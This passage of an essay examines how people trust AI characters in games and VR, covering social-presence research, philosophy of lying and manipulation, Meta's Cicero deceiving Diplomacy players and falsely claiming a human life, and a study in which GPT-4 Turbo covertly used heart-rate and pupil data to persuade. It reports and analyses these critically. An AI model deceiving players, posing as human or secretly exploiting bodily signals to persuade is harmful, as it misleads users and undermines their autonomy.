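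Heyselaar also suggests that people today may assume computers share data, and so may have been polite on both machines. Her averages are close to that of the original polite group, which fits this explanation, although samples collected decades apart can differ for many reasons. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 users of handheld devices were also no more polite when the device was present and, if anything, were more critical.

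These failures count against the claim that almost any social cue is enough. They are weaker evidence about a character like Ella, because Heyselaar's computer had no face or voice and avoided the word "I". *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* found that a chatbot's human-sounding style still increased social presence, though effects were generally smaller than in the original 2019 study. Gambino, Fox and Ratan's *Building a Stronger CASA* concludes that the theory needs expanding because both people and technologies have changed.

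The main rival to CASA is psychologist Jim Blascovich's threshold model of social influence. *Moral conformity in a digital world* explains that influence in this model grows with social presence, which depends on how far people believe that a figure represents a real person and on how realistically it behaves. A friend's avatar can make a player blush even if it is just a block with two eyes. A character that the player knows to be a program has to behave much more realistically to have the same effect. Quick, automatic reactions are an exception. Under the model, they should be the same whether the figure represents a person or a program.

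### Programs compared with people

Researchers can test these theories by keeping the figure's behaviour the same and changing only what people believe about who controls it. Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015), in *Avatars Versus Agents*, combined studies of this kind and found that avatars (figures controlled by people) generally had more social influence than agents (figures controlled by computers). This supports the threshold model. However, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, object that Fox and colleagues merged ratings, emotions, bodily reactions and task performance into one measure of influence. A single average would hide a case where a player likes an agent less than an avatar but follows its directions just as readily.

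In a 2023 meta-analysis of 20 virtual reality studies with 911 participants, Felnhofer, Knaust and Weiss found that people who believed a figure was human reported more social presence (Hedges' g = 0.65) and judged it more favourably (g = 0.30) than people who believed it was controlled by a computer. They found no effect on behaviour. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.65 means that a random person from the "human" group has about a 68% chance of reporting more social presence than a random person from the "computer" group.

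Zhou and colleagues' review was much broader, covering 146 studies of chatbots, robots and virtual humans. They included only experiments in which the supposed program and the supposed human performed equally well, though their looks and voices could differ. In the table, a negative number means people showed less of the response towards a program than towards a human.

| Response | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
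|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Rating the partner as trustworthy | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |
| Taking advice and adapting to the partner | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | 22 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |
| Feeling social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Liking the partner | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 | 28 |
| Judging the partner competent | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
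| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Helping or sharing | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |

On average, people liked programs less than humans and were much less generous to them, but relied on them about as much. The evidence on reliance is fairly strong, since the confidence interval allows only a small difference. People may also rate programs as slightly less trustworthy, but the evidence for this is less clear.

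Neither theory explains the whole table. CASA predicts the results for reliance and advice well, but those for helping and responsibility badly. The threshold model correctly predicts less liking and social presence. It also predicts less trust, because trust is a deliberate judgement, but that gap is small or missing. The model's exception for automatic reactions is doubtful too. According to *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, Lim and Reeves found that players were more physiologically aroused during a game when they thought their opponent was a person.

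Trust may hold up because people trust programs on different grounds than they trust humans. They may doubt that a program means well but expect it to be accurate. Syracuse University's *How Much Do We Trust Virtual Influencers?* (2025) describes this as the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. Similarly, *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) found across 327 studies that customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but value how well they perform.

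Zhou and colleagues found the largest gap in liking in games (g = −0.83), though from only four studies. Across all settings, the gap almost vanished when the supposed program and the supposed human looked alike (−0.06, compared with −0.54 when they did not). A conversational character with the same kind of body as the players' avatars might therefore lose much of the disadvantage. However, the analysis provides little evidence about language models, because the literature search ended in February 2024 and some of the "programs" were actually people.

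### Language-model characters in virtual reality

Experiments with the newer characters are small and mostly measure how pleasant people find the characters. Özkaya and colleagues widened their review to related topics because so few studies dealt only with language models in VR games. The studies below used staged scenes, a virtual classroom and a survey.

Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, tested how slow replies affect people's impressions of virtual characters. In a virtual shop, hotel and museum, 54 people spoke freely with nine characters, who answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, a character did nothing, displayed a loading icon, or touched its chin or head and said something like "Hmm, let's see...". When characters did nothing, the longest delay made them seem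 less competent and less pleasant than the shortest. When asked for their favourite character, 31 people chose one that had answered after 1.5 seconds. The gestures and spoken phrases made replies feel faster but did not significantly improve any other rating.

The researchers suggest that delay also reduces trust, but they did not measure trust separately. The closest item was whether a character was "reliable, competent, and interactive", and a slow character could score lower on it just for being less interactive.

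*Dynamic Multimodal Expression Generation for LLM-Driven Pedagogical Agents* (Wan, Song and Yang, 2026) reports a second experiment, which varied the speech and gestures of a virtual teacher. Each of 36 students questioned four versions of the teacher, which combined flat or varied speech with default or meaningful gestures. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average rating for usefulness rose from −0.95 for the plainest version to 1.25 for the most expressive. The rating for human-likeness rose from −1.40 to 0.20, so students could find the teacher useful without finding it very human. Varied speech helped more than meaningful gestures did.

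The students did not take a test, so the result shows only that they felt they were learning more. Wan and colleagues did not measure trust either. Part of the improvement came from pauses and fillers such as "umm" that the model added when explaining difficult ideas. One student said the pauses made it seem like an instructor "speaking while thinking". But the model added them because it was prompted to, and Maslych and colleagues' characters scratched their heads during delays that the experimenters had imposed. Such behaviour makes a character more believable without making its answers more reliable.

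Creators may soon be able to control a character's body language as easily as its words. In *Can LLMs Generate Behaviors for Embodied Virtual Agents Based on Personality Traits?*, Han, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose from a list of expressions, movements and speaking styles, including a coy smile, leaning forward and a quiet voice. People could recognise the intended introvert or extrovert. The study was about whether people recognised a personality, not whether they trusted it. Facial expressions probably affect trust, and *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient for Breaking Bad News* (2026) cites evaluations that link certain sad or warm expressions to it. It also warns that expressions of the wrong intensity can put people off, and that few studies have isolated the effect of intensity.

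More realism can also make a character worse. The uncanny valley is the unease that people may feel when a figure looks almost human but has small flaws. *Wait for It* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people felt more social presence with less humanlike figures, perhaps because a very realistic body raises expectations that its behaviour fails to meet. Some of Wan and colleagues' students similarly complained that stiff gestures made the teacher seem less human.

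Only one study here measured trust, and its participants read about a headset with speech interaction rather than meeting a character. Bozkir and Kasneci (2025), in *Exploring User Acceptance and Concerns toward LLM-powered Conversational Agents*, surveyed 1,036 people in Germany. The descriptions varied the setting (virtual or mixed reality), the speech interface (simple voice commands or a language model) and where speech was processed (on the device, on the user's own server or in the cloud). None of these made a significant difference. Across all versions, people expected the technology to be fun, at about 4.0 out of 5, but their trust averaged only about 2.7.

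People who used generative AI more each day reported more trust, perhaps because experience builds trust or because trusting people use AI more. Although average trust was low, someone who reports being wary of the technology in a survey may still trust a character enough to follow its directions during a match.

Quicker replies and livelier speech made characters seem more likeable and more capable. It is still unclear whether they also made people believe what the characters said.

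### Confiding in a program

Trust also affects what people tell a character. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California published an experiment in which 239 adults took part in a simulated clinic intake interview with a virtual human. Hatmaker writes in *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor* that the researchers told half the participants that a computer controlled the virtual human and the other half that a person did. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things and answered more openly, according to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* Lucas and colleagues attributed this to the sense that "no one is observing or judging".

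Here, knowing that the character was artificial increased its influence. Zhou and colleagues found an average effect of nearly zero on disclosure, which suggests that this does not happen everywhere. The difference could arise because a patient who might be ashamed of the answer has more to gain from talking to a machine than someone making small talk does, but nine studies are too few to settle this. There is no sign that people generally hold back because their partner is a program.

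Privacy may not be the only reason people confide in a virtual interviewer. Chief Healthcare Executive, a trade publication, describes a study in which soldiers reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than in a survey, even an anonymous one. A second sample of 132 people showed a tendency in the same direction. The researchers thought the interviewer combined the privacy of a machine with the comfort of company. *It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, similarly stresses that designers should make such interviewers supportive and "safe". But an interview differs from a questionnaire in many ways, so comparing the two can't show how much the virtual body contributed.

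In a game, the feeling that nobody is listening can be wrong. Ally, for example, keeps personal details from one match to the next. That feeling would also help chatbots built to extract personal facts. The people in Lucas's study at least knew they were answering a clinic's questions, whereas a player chatting to a guard at a gate may not think of the conversation as an interview.

### Borrowed credibility

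A character can also start with credibility it has not earned. *Wait for It* cites a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) of language-model characters in VR, in which resemblance to a known person and expertise both influenced how credible and trustworthy people found the characters. A loved franchise or a famous voice would probably have a similar effect, though the study does not show how strong it would be.

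Fortnite players already knew Darth Vader when he began answering them in James Earl Jones's voice. They might not have believed everything a villain said, but they could reasonably assume from the voice that the character was official and that a large company had approved what it might say. That was true of Vader, but the same assumption is riskier with the ready-made Fortnite characters that creators are free to rewrite. A player may recognise the character without realising that a stranger wrote its instructions.

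Acting as a guide also makes a character more credible. Players follow a guide because it usually knows where things are, and each correct direction gives them a reason to believe the next one. Julia earned trust this way with its directions, and Ally can do the same with reports that come from the game engine. But players may extend that trust to subjects where the guide has no such source. If Ella has been right about the ammunition all evening, a player may also believe what she says about herself or about life outside the game.

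Errors can take this credibility away. Syracuse University lists inconsistent or unresponsive communication, socially inappropriate behaviour and a lack of openness about being virtual among the things that erode trust in virtual figures. If people trust a character because they expect machines to be accurate, a mistake should be especially damaging, but only if they notice it. A player who hears Ella miscount the bullets can see the mistake on the screen, but nothing there will show that she is wrong about the world outside the match, so the player may go on trusting her.

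## When a character in a fiction deceives or manipulates its user

If Ella tells a player something false about the world outside the match, she has probably made a mistake. A murder suspect who gives a false alibi in a detective game is meant to mislead the player, because the game would be dull if she confessed at once. Players enjoy many of the falsehoods in games, so a falsehood alone doesn't show that anyone has wronged them. That also depends on what the player agreed to, what the falsehood affects and who meant it to mislead.

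### Lies, bluffs and pretence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. The statement is still a lie if the listener sees through it, or even if it happens to be true. Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief, so an attempt that fools nobody is not deception. Someone can also deceive without making a false statement, for instance by packing a suitcase as if for a holiday, asking a question or telling a misleading truth. In one example of a misleading truth, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully answers that the ex has been ill for a fortnight, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him last night.

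Someone who is pretending doesn't intend the audience to believe the words, so an actor who says on stage that he is dying is not lying. But suppose he says the line to make the audience think that he, and not just his character, has a fatal disease. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a lie, because some think that an actor on stage asserts nothing. If the audience believes it, though, he has deceived them, and he can claim that he was only acting.

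A successful bluff in poker deceives the other players, who form a false belief about the cards, but they had no right to rely on the bet. The philosopher Thomas Carson says something similar about hardened negotiators who routinely misstate the highest price they would pay. Each knows the other does this, so neither "warrants" (guarantees) the truth of such statements, and on Carson's account they are not lying to each other.

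These definitions assume a speaker with beliefs and intentions, which a language model may not have. But a character's creator has both and can lie to players through the character, much as a person can lie to a bank by typing false answers into a cash machine. Under the traditional definition, the player who tells the guard at the gate that he has won ten duels is not lying to the guard, because the guard is not a person.

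### Competing accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is harder to define, partly because it can work without any false statement. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their explanation that people are not conscious of such influence and could not easily become aware of it. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions.

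In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. In 2025 he extended the account to cover pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement.

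The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has suggested that influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday idea of manipulation, but thinks an approximate one would be enough to support a legal right against its worst forms.

Suppose a companion character sulks whenever the player wants to log off. The sulking is obvious, so it is hard to class as manipulation on Susser and colleagues' hidden-influence account, as are nagging and guilt trips. It is easily classed as manipulation on Noggle's account, because guilt about closing a program is misplaced, and on Sunstein's, because a sulk gives the player nothing to think about. Now suppose a merchant's software secretly works out which arguments appeal to a player, but uses only sound ones that bear on the purchase.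 Susser and colleagues would have reason to object to the secrecy, while Noggle and Sunstein would have much less reason to object.

All these accounts of manipulation also cover things that players like. A game may secretly become easier for someone who keeps losing. A horror game makes players afraid of a monster that doesn't exist, and its music affects their feelings without giving them reasons. Calling an influence manipulative therefore doesn't settle whether it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that misdirection in games and playing on emotions in drama may not be wrong, even though manipulation usually is.

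### What players agree to

The usual defence of trickery in games is that the players consented to it. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Players agree to let the game fool them.
2. A character speaks within the game.
3. A falsehood does not wrong people who have agreed to hear it.
4. Therefore, a character's falsehoods wrong nobody.

The idea behind the third step is old. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that telling an untruth to someone who has expressly consented to it is not lying, because a willing person suffers no wrong.

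Players who start a game agree to be deceived, but only in ways they could expect. Poker players accept bluffs but not marked cards. Players need a rough idea of what the game may hide from them and what they could lose, but they don't need the details in advance. Someone who starts a detective game, for example, agrees not to know which suspects are lying. Players can often infer what to expect from the genre, but a Fortnite player who visits several creators' islands in one evening has to guess again on each.

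Consent is weaker when the player doesn't know the operator's aim. For example, an innkeeper might beg the hero to stay for one more story because the operator has instructed the model to make sessions longer, while the player assumes that the writer wanted a cosy scene. The player agreed to an innkeeper with invented motives, but had no chance to accept or refuse the operator's real one. The innkeeper fits the philosopher Radim Belohrad's view that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, though this is too strong as a general rule, since a teenager who manipulates by nagging for a new phone hides nothing.

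Children's consent should be taken to cover only what they can understand. A young child can agree to play hide-and-seek, tricks included, because the worst outcome is a lost round. To agree to a sales pitch from a favourite cartoon character, the child would have to understand money and advertising and know who profits. A parent can switch the feature on, but that doesn't help the child recognise the pitch in the middle of a story. Limiting consent in this way makes more sense than Grotius's view that nobody can lie to children because they lack the right to judge for themselves. Taken literally, his view would let a merchant character tell a seven-year-old anything without lying, and critics have objected that such definitions are morally lax.

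Scripted NPCs nearly always spoke within the game, because a writer chose every subject they could talk about. A conversational character, such as an innkeeper, may also answer a player who asks whether the company keeps recordings. Even if the innkeeper answers in character, the answer is about the real world, and the player may well rely on it. Jokes can hide deception in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a con man who jokes to his victim that he is a billionaire, which is why he drinks in such a dive, and hopes the victim will conclude that he is a rich man in disguise.

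Finally, players can consent only for themselves. If a character tells one player that another real player cheats, the second player may lose friends over a story without having agreed to be part of it. The argument also applies only to falsehoods, so it cannot be used to defend the sulking companion, who may not have said anything untrue.

### Effects that leave the game

An alternative is to judge a falsehood by what it affects rather than where the character says it. Then "it's only a game" is not a sufficient excuse if the falsehood affects the player's real money, personal data, beliefs about the world or real relationships. A designer can often check for these effects in advance, which is easier than finding out what thousands of players thought they were agreeing to.

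The test is more useful for identifying falsehoods that need further justification than for deciding whether they have it. Treating every falsehood it identifies as wrong would be too strict. A game set in ancient Rome may leave players believing in a battle that never took place, but historical novels do that too, and most readers allow for some invention. A character that helps to keep a surprise party secret affects a real friendship, but hardly anyone would mind.

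A merchant character might falsely swear that a potion cures poison, and a player who drinks it might die in a cave and lose ten minutes and 500 coins. That is a fair trick in a game with shady merchants. But if the operator starts selling coins at $8 per thousand, the same lie costs a player who bought them $4. Somebody therefore has to check old dialogue whenever the game's economy changes.

Another merchant says that a cloak, sold for real money, is half price until sunset, although it has never sold for more. A player who agrees to meet a roguish merchant hasn't agreed to be misled about the cloak's earlier price, which is a fact about the operator's shop that the player may have no other way to check. The merchant's defenders might compare him to Carson's negotiators and say that nobody expects a rogue to be honest about prices, but both negotiators know the custom and can bluff in return,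 and the player can't do that at a checkout page.

The suspect in the detective game passes the test with her false alibi, however long it fools the player. She might also ask, "And where were you last night?" Some players will invent an answer, but others will tell the truth, and the software may store it. The question contains no false statement, but if the creator included it to collect such facts while making it look like banter, the creator deceives the players who take it as banter.

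A companion who says "I missed you" is a harder case. The software didn't miss anyone, but within the story the line can be true of a squire who waited at the camp, and many players will hear it as a greeting. Polite untruths work in a similar way. A visitor told by a servant that "Madam is not at home" may understand that Madam is upstairs and doesn't want company, in which case the servant hasn't deceived anyone. This works only if both sides know the convention. A lonely player who takes the companion literally might leave a dinner with friends early to get back to it. The same words are harder to defend in a phone notification, which isn't part of a scene. Within the game, much depends on how each player takes the line, which the operator often can't know.

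A quest giver who praises a real brand of running shoes may be telling the truth, but the player doesn't know that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. Susser and colleagues' account best explains the problem, because the reason for the praise is hidden. On Noggle's account, there is little to object to if the shoes deserve the praise and matter to the player. A billboard in the same village would at least look like an advertisement. The test should therefore cover hidden influence as well as falsehoods.

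A character may also say that it is human. A guard who says so to a suspicious elf is telling the truth within the story, but if the player breaks off and asks whether a real person is speaking, the same answer is false. The program may not be able to tell which question the player means. If there is doubt, it should treat the question as sincere and say that it is a program. This may spoil a moment of the game, but a false answer to a sincere question is much worse because it may lead the player to confide in somebody who doesn't exist.

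### Lines that nobody wrote

A writer who scripts a merchant's false claim about a discount deceives the players who believe it, but a conversational character's claim may have no such writer. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. This definition doesn't depend on the deceiver's own beliefs or intentions, so people can apply it to a language model playing a merchant that regularly invents discounts because they sell cloaks.

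However, it doesn't identify who is to blame, and it also covers the suspect in the detective game, who systematically misleads players to make a good puzzle. Looking at what the people involved asked for and knew helps to assign blame. If a creator writes a persona prompt telling the character never to admit to being a program, the creator intends players to believe something false. If players do believe it, the creator has deceived them, even though the model generated the words.

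Suppose instead that the prompt only tells the merchant to sell as many cloaks as possible, and the model makes up a discount. The creator didn't intend that falsehood but did nothing to prevent it. This case fits the philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, in which a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related option, calling an algorithm manipulative when its designer didn't take enough care to avoid such influence. By contrast, a guard who has no instructions on the subject and sends a player to a blacksmith who isn't there makes an ordinary error.

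An error can become more serious if the people in charge learn about it and don't correct it. An operator that has read fifty complaints about the same false discount and does nothing is knowingly letting more players believe it. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would call this deception by omission. Others would not call it deception, but the operator can no longer say that it didn't know. A creator may never see those complaints, so it is reasonable to hold creators responsible for what their prompts ask for, and operators for patterns that only they can see.

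### Did Cicero lie?

Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe just before the First World War. Players make private deals that nobody has to keep, then all submit their moves at once, so betrayal is part of the game. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) reported that Cicero scored more than twice the average of its 82 human opponents over 40 online games. They wrote that they had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

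The claim rested on how Cicero produced its messages. A planning component predicted what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages to match a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it was talking to. For the current turn, Cicero's moves in this set were the ones it actually planned to make. Filters removed many of the messages that contradicted the plan, as well as messages that would have weakened Cicero's position by revealing too much. Noam Brown, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information".

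This design made broken promises possible. Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and it gave only a little weight to consistency with its conversations when choosing its final move. For later turns, it based its messages on moves from a model that imitated human players, not on moves from its planner. A promise could therefore match Cicero's plan when it was sent but no longer match it a few minutes later.

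Mike Lewis, another of the researchers, said that Cicero was designed never to backstab intentionally. Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its plan, because it had arranged the attack before it made the promise.

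That is strong evidence against Lewis's claim, though not quite conclusive. The plan might have changed twice, and the messages alone don't show which planned moves the software used to write each one. Courthouse News commented that it was unclear whether Meta had lied or Cicero had become dishonest on its own, if Park was right. Meta's researchers may also have believed what they wrote and overestimated how well their design worked.

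In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero broke its word. They ran 24 games in which two to four people, who knew that a program was taking part, played against copies of Cicero. Software detected broken commitments, meaning moves that a player agreed to in a message but did not make, in 1.5% of messages between people and 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people. Yet people marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's.

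These figures are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and the software missed promises of a general alliance. A player may also make a promise sincerely and then change plans, so a broken commitment is not necessarily a lie. The human players labelled their own lies but Cicero could not, so the study can't show how often Cicero's messages contradicted its plan at the time.

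The player who believed Cicero about the North Sea had little to complain of, because people who play Diplomacy accept that they may be deceived. It is harder to excuse a much less important message that Cicero sent after its servers went down for ten minutes during a game. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This claim was about life outside the game, and it supported the false belief that the opponent was a person. The website had told users that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell the players in these games that one of their opponents was a program until the research was over.

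Nobody at Meta wrote the excuse about the girlfriend, but the company should have expected Cicero to sometimes claim to have a human life. Meta had trained the program on nearly 13 million messages between human players and then entered it in games anonymously.

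## Persuasion that adapts to the user's reactions

In the summer of 2008, a group of American officials and outside experts studied how virtual worlds might affect national security. They wrote *3D Cyberspace Spillover* (2008) for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. They argued that immersion makes virtual worlds "a particularly powerful medium to influence behavior", including behaviour offline, and expected America's adversaries to use them for propaganda and recruitment.

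In their most memorable example, supporters would build a lifelike virtual Osama bin Laden, animate it with his many voice recordings and have it preach and issue religious rulings for hundreds of years. In 2008 someone would have had to write each new sermon. A language model with a suitable persona prompt could now produce them on request and answer questions afterwards.

The authors worried more about games with a political message hidden in the rules, because players learn a rule by acting on it and may never notice that it makes an argument. But they doubted such manipulation would work for long, because experienced players test a game's limits and work out what its designers intended. More manipulative techniques might not survive these players' "scrutiny and ridicule", and might backfire as subliminal advertising tends to do. Fortnite's players gave this view some support when they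 quickly got Darth Vader to swear.

There was little evidence for either the warning or the reassurance. *Assessing the Intelligence Implications of Virtual Worlds* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes an admission in the ODNI report that much public information about terrorists in virtual worlds was "speculative rather than based upon substantive evidence". On influence more generally, the ODNI report cites some laboratory work, including a Stanford experiment in which people found a virtual figure friendlier when it copied their head movements.

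### Rosenberg's thermostat

Louis Rosenberg, who warned of the "evil twin", uses control theory to describe how a character might persuade people in *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion* (2023). Control theory is the branch of engineering behind devices such as thermostats. A thermostat compares a house's temperature with the one its owner has chosen, and switches the heater on or off to close the gap. In Rosenberg's version, the user takes the place of the house, a paying sponsor chooses the goal, and a character acts as the heater.

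Rosenberg uses the term "virtual spokespeople" for characters that look and talk like other users, or like cute creatures if the target is a child, and promote something in conversation for a sponsor. Sometimes they don't need to address the target. In one of his examples, a user sits in a virtual coffeehouse and overhears a couple at the next table praising their new car. The software has put the couple there for this user alone. If the user's pupils widen when the couple mention horsepower, they talk more about performance. If the user's blood pressure rises when they mention self-driving, they drop the subject.

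The argument has four premises:

1. The platform can sense how a person reacts.
2. A character can change its message in response.
3. The changed message persuades better than an unchanged one would.
4. The person can't tell that this is happening.

Rosenberg concludes that such characters could become more effective tools of manipulation than any earlier medium. The first three premises alone would imply greater persuasive power. The user's ignorance matters because people can discount a sales pitch when they recognise it. In VentureBeat, Rosenberg wrote that if promotional characters pass for ordinary users, "our natural skepticism to advertising will not protect us".

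Human salespeople have always watched their customers' faces, but Rosenberg argues in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) that the customer can at least read the salesperson too. A virtual character may have a file on the customer, while its own age, accent and smile are invented and reveal nothing about who is behind it. The platform can also remember which tactics worked on someone and use them again through a different character. A player might not realize that the innkeeper, the blacksmith and the guard he has met are all run by one system, which has had three chances to study him.

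These are good reasons to expect an unequal conversation. They don't establish how much more the better-informed side will sell.

### One sale, turn by turn

Rosenberg presents the loop as a diagram, but two lines are enough to write it down:

error = target − estimate

next action = the message expected to leave the smallest error after the player's next reaction

Suppose a merchant character is selling a cloak for $6 of real money. The target is a probability of 1, meaning that the player will certainly buy. The estimate is the software's guess at that probability, based on everything it has sensed so far. The numbers below are made up.

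| The merchant talks about | The player's reaction | Estimate | Error | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cloak's colour | Looks at the door | 0.20 | 0.80 | Drop the colour and mention a famous owner |
| A champion who wears one | Steps closer and asks who it is | 0.45 | 0.55 | Say more about status |
| How other players will notice it | Asks the price | 0.60 | 0.40 | State the price |
| The price | Pauses, then speaks more quietly | 0.35 | 0.65 | Explain how long the cloak lasts |
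| Using it in every future season | Laughs and agrees to buy | 1.00 | 0.00 | Stop selling |

The merchant in this example can adapt to the player without medical sensors. The game engine already tracks where the player is standing and looking, and the microphone picks up the pause and the lower voice. A headset could also measure heart rate and pupil size, which might reveal an interest that the player is trying to hide.

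The comparison with a thermostat is weakest where the system estimates the user's state. A thermostat can measure temperature, but the merchant has to infer a player's wish to buy a cloak from signs that can have other causes. Pupils also widen in dim light, and a player may pause because somebody is at the front door. If the merchant mistakes that pause for an objection to the price, it will answer an objection that the player didn't have and may now start to consider. Rosenberg's examples illustrate the difficulty. In the 2023 coffeehouse, wider pupils are a sign of interest, while in the 2026 version, narrower pupils show that something provocative has caught the user's attention.

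The effect of the next action is uncertain too. Praise of a champion may attract one player and annoy another, whereas a heater always makes a house warmer. A merchant may also have only five or six turns before the player leaves, while a thermostat can take thousands of readings. A platform could therefore run every step of the loop correctly and still sell no more cloaks than it would with a well-written fixed speech.

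### A chatbot that receives the user's heart rate

In *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues reported an experiment that comes close to this loop. They recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through a university and gave each a virtual reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measure the pupils. Participants rated their agreement with 20 statements about everyday subjects, such as education and social media, from 1 to 7, then picked four on which they held a clear view. GPT-4 Turbo argued against each view in a separate spoken conversation of six to eight minutes, using no more than two sentences at a time.

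In two of the four conversations, the model received figures after each turn showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied, along with the resting levels of both. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, it received neither the figures nor the instructions. The headset stayed the same throughout, so people couldn't tell the conversations apart by the equipment.

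Participants had the first two conversations without knowing that the chatbot could use their bodily signals. It used the signals in only one of these conversations, and the order varied between participants. The experimenter then told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had one more conversation of each kind. In the one without signals, they therefore believed that the chatbot was reading their signals when it wasn't.

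When the sensing was secret, it raised the chatbot's average persuasiveness rating by 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17), from 2.33 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale. This is a large difference, but even the higher average is below the middle of the scale.

The researchers also compared people's opinions before and after each conversation. They left out three conversations in which the person started out neutral, because the chatbot had no opposite side to take.

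| Change in opinion | Signals passed to the model | Signals withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the chatbot's position | 25 | 12 |
| None | 16 | 28 |
| Away from the chatbot's position | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | 46 |

With the signals, 25 of 47 conversations (53%) moved the person towards the chatbot, compared with 12 of 46 (26%) without them. The share of conversations with movement roughly doubled, while the odds, which are the number of conversations with movement divided by the number without, roughly tripled from 12/34 (0.35) to 25/22 (1.14). This is an odds ratio of 3.22. Wei and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for each person having several conversations, gives 3.20, with a confidence interval from 1.50 to 6.80. The average additional shift was just 0.57 points.

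After the experimenter revealed the sensing, persuasiveness ratings fell, much more for the version with signals than for the one without. The advantage of the version with signals shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. The amount people changed their opinions did not show a similar drop. People may have thought less of the chatbot once they knew about the sensing without becoming harder to sway, but 24 participants are too few to establish that. Because the revelation always came halfway through, tiredness or boredom with being contradicted could also have lowered the ratings. One participant said of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

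A bigger difficulty is that the signals and the instruction to adapt always came together in the main study. Beforehand, four researchers had judged sample replies without knowing how the model had produced them. They saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the signals and the instruction, in 38 with the instruction alone and in 7 with the signals alone. So the model needed the signals to produce replies that looked adapted. But a model told about a jump in heart rate can respond to an emotion the user isn't feeling, and the reply will look just as well adapted.

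Giving the model the same instruction with another person's heart rate would have been a better comparison. If people found that version equally persuasive, the benefit would have come from the change in the chatbot's manner, not from reading the listener. There is some reason to suspect this, because an average of 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark with signals, compared with 92% without them, and the conversations with signals were slightly shorter. A creator who wanted a more assertive merchant could instead write that into the persona prompt.

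The study has other limits. It measured persuasiveness with a single rating, had a different topic for each conversation, and used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by 2026. The researchers left out an avatar because people react socially to bodies, so the chatbot was only a voice in a plain room, without the face that Rosenberg's spokespeople would have. Participants also did not have to spend any money. Wei and colleagues cite two studies of charity chatbots in which changing the chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

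### Personal targeting in text

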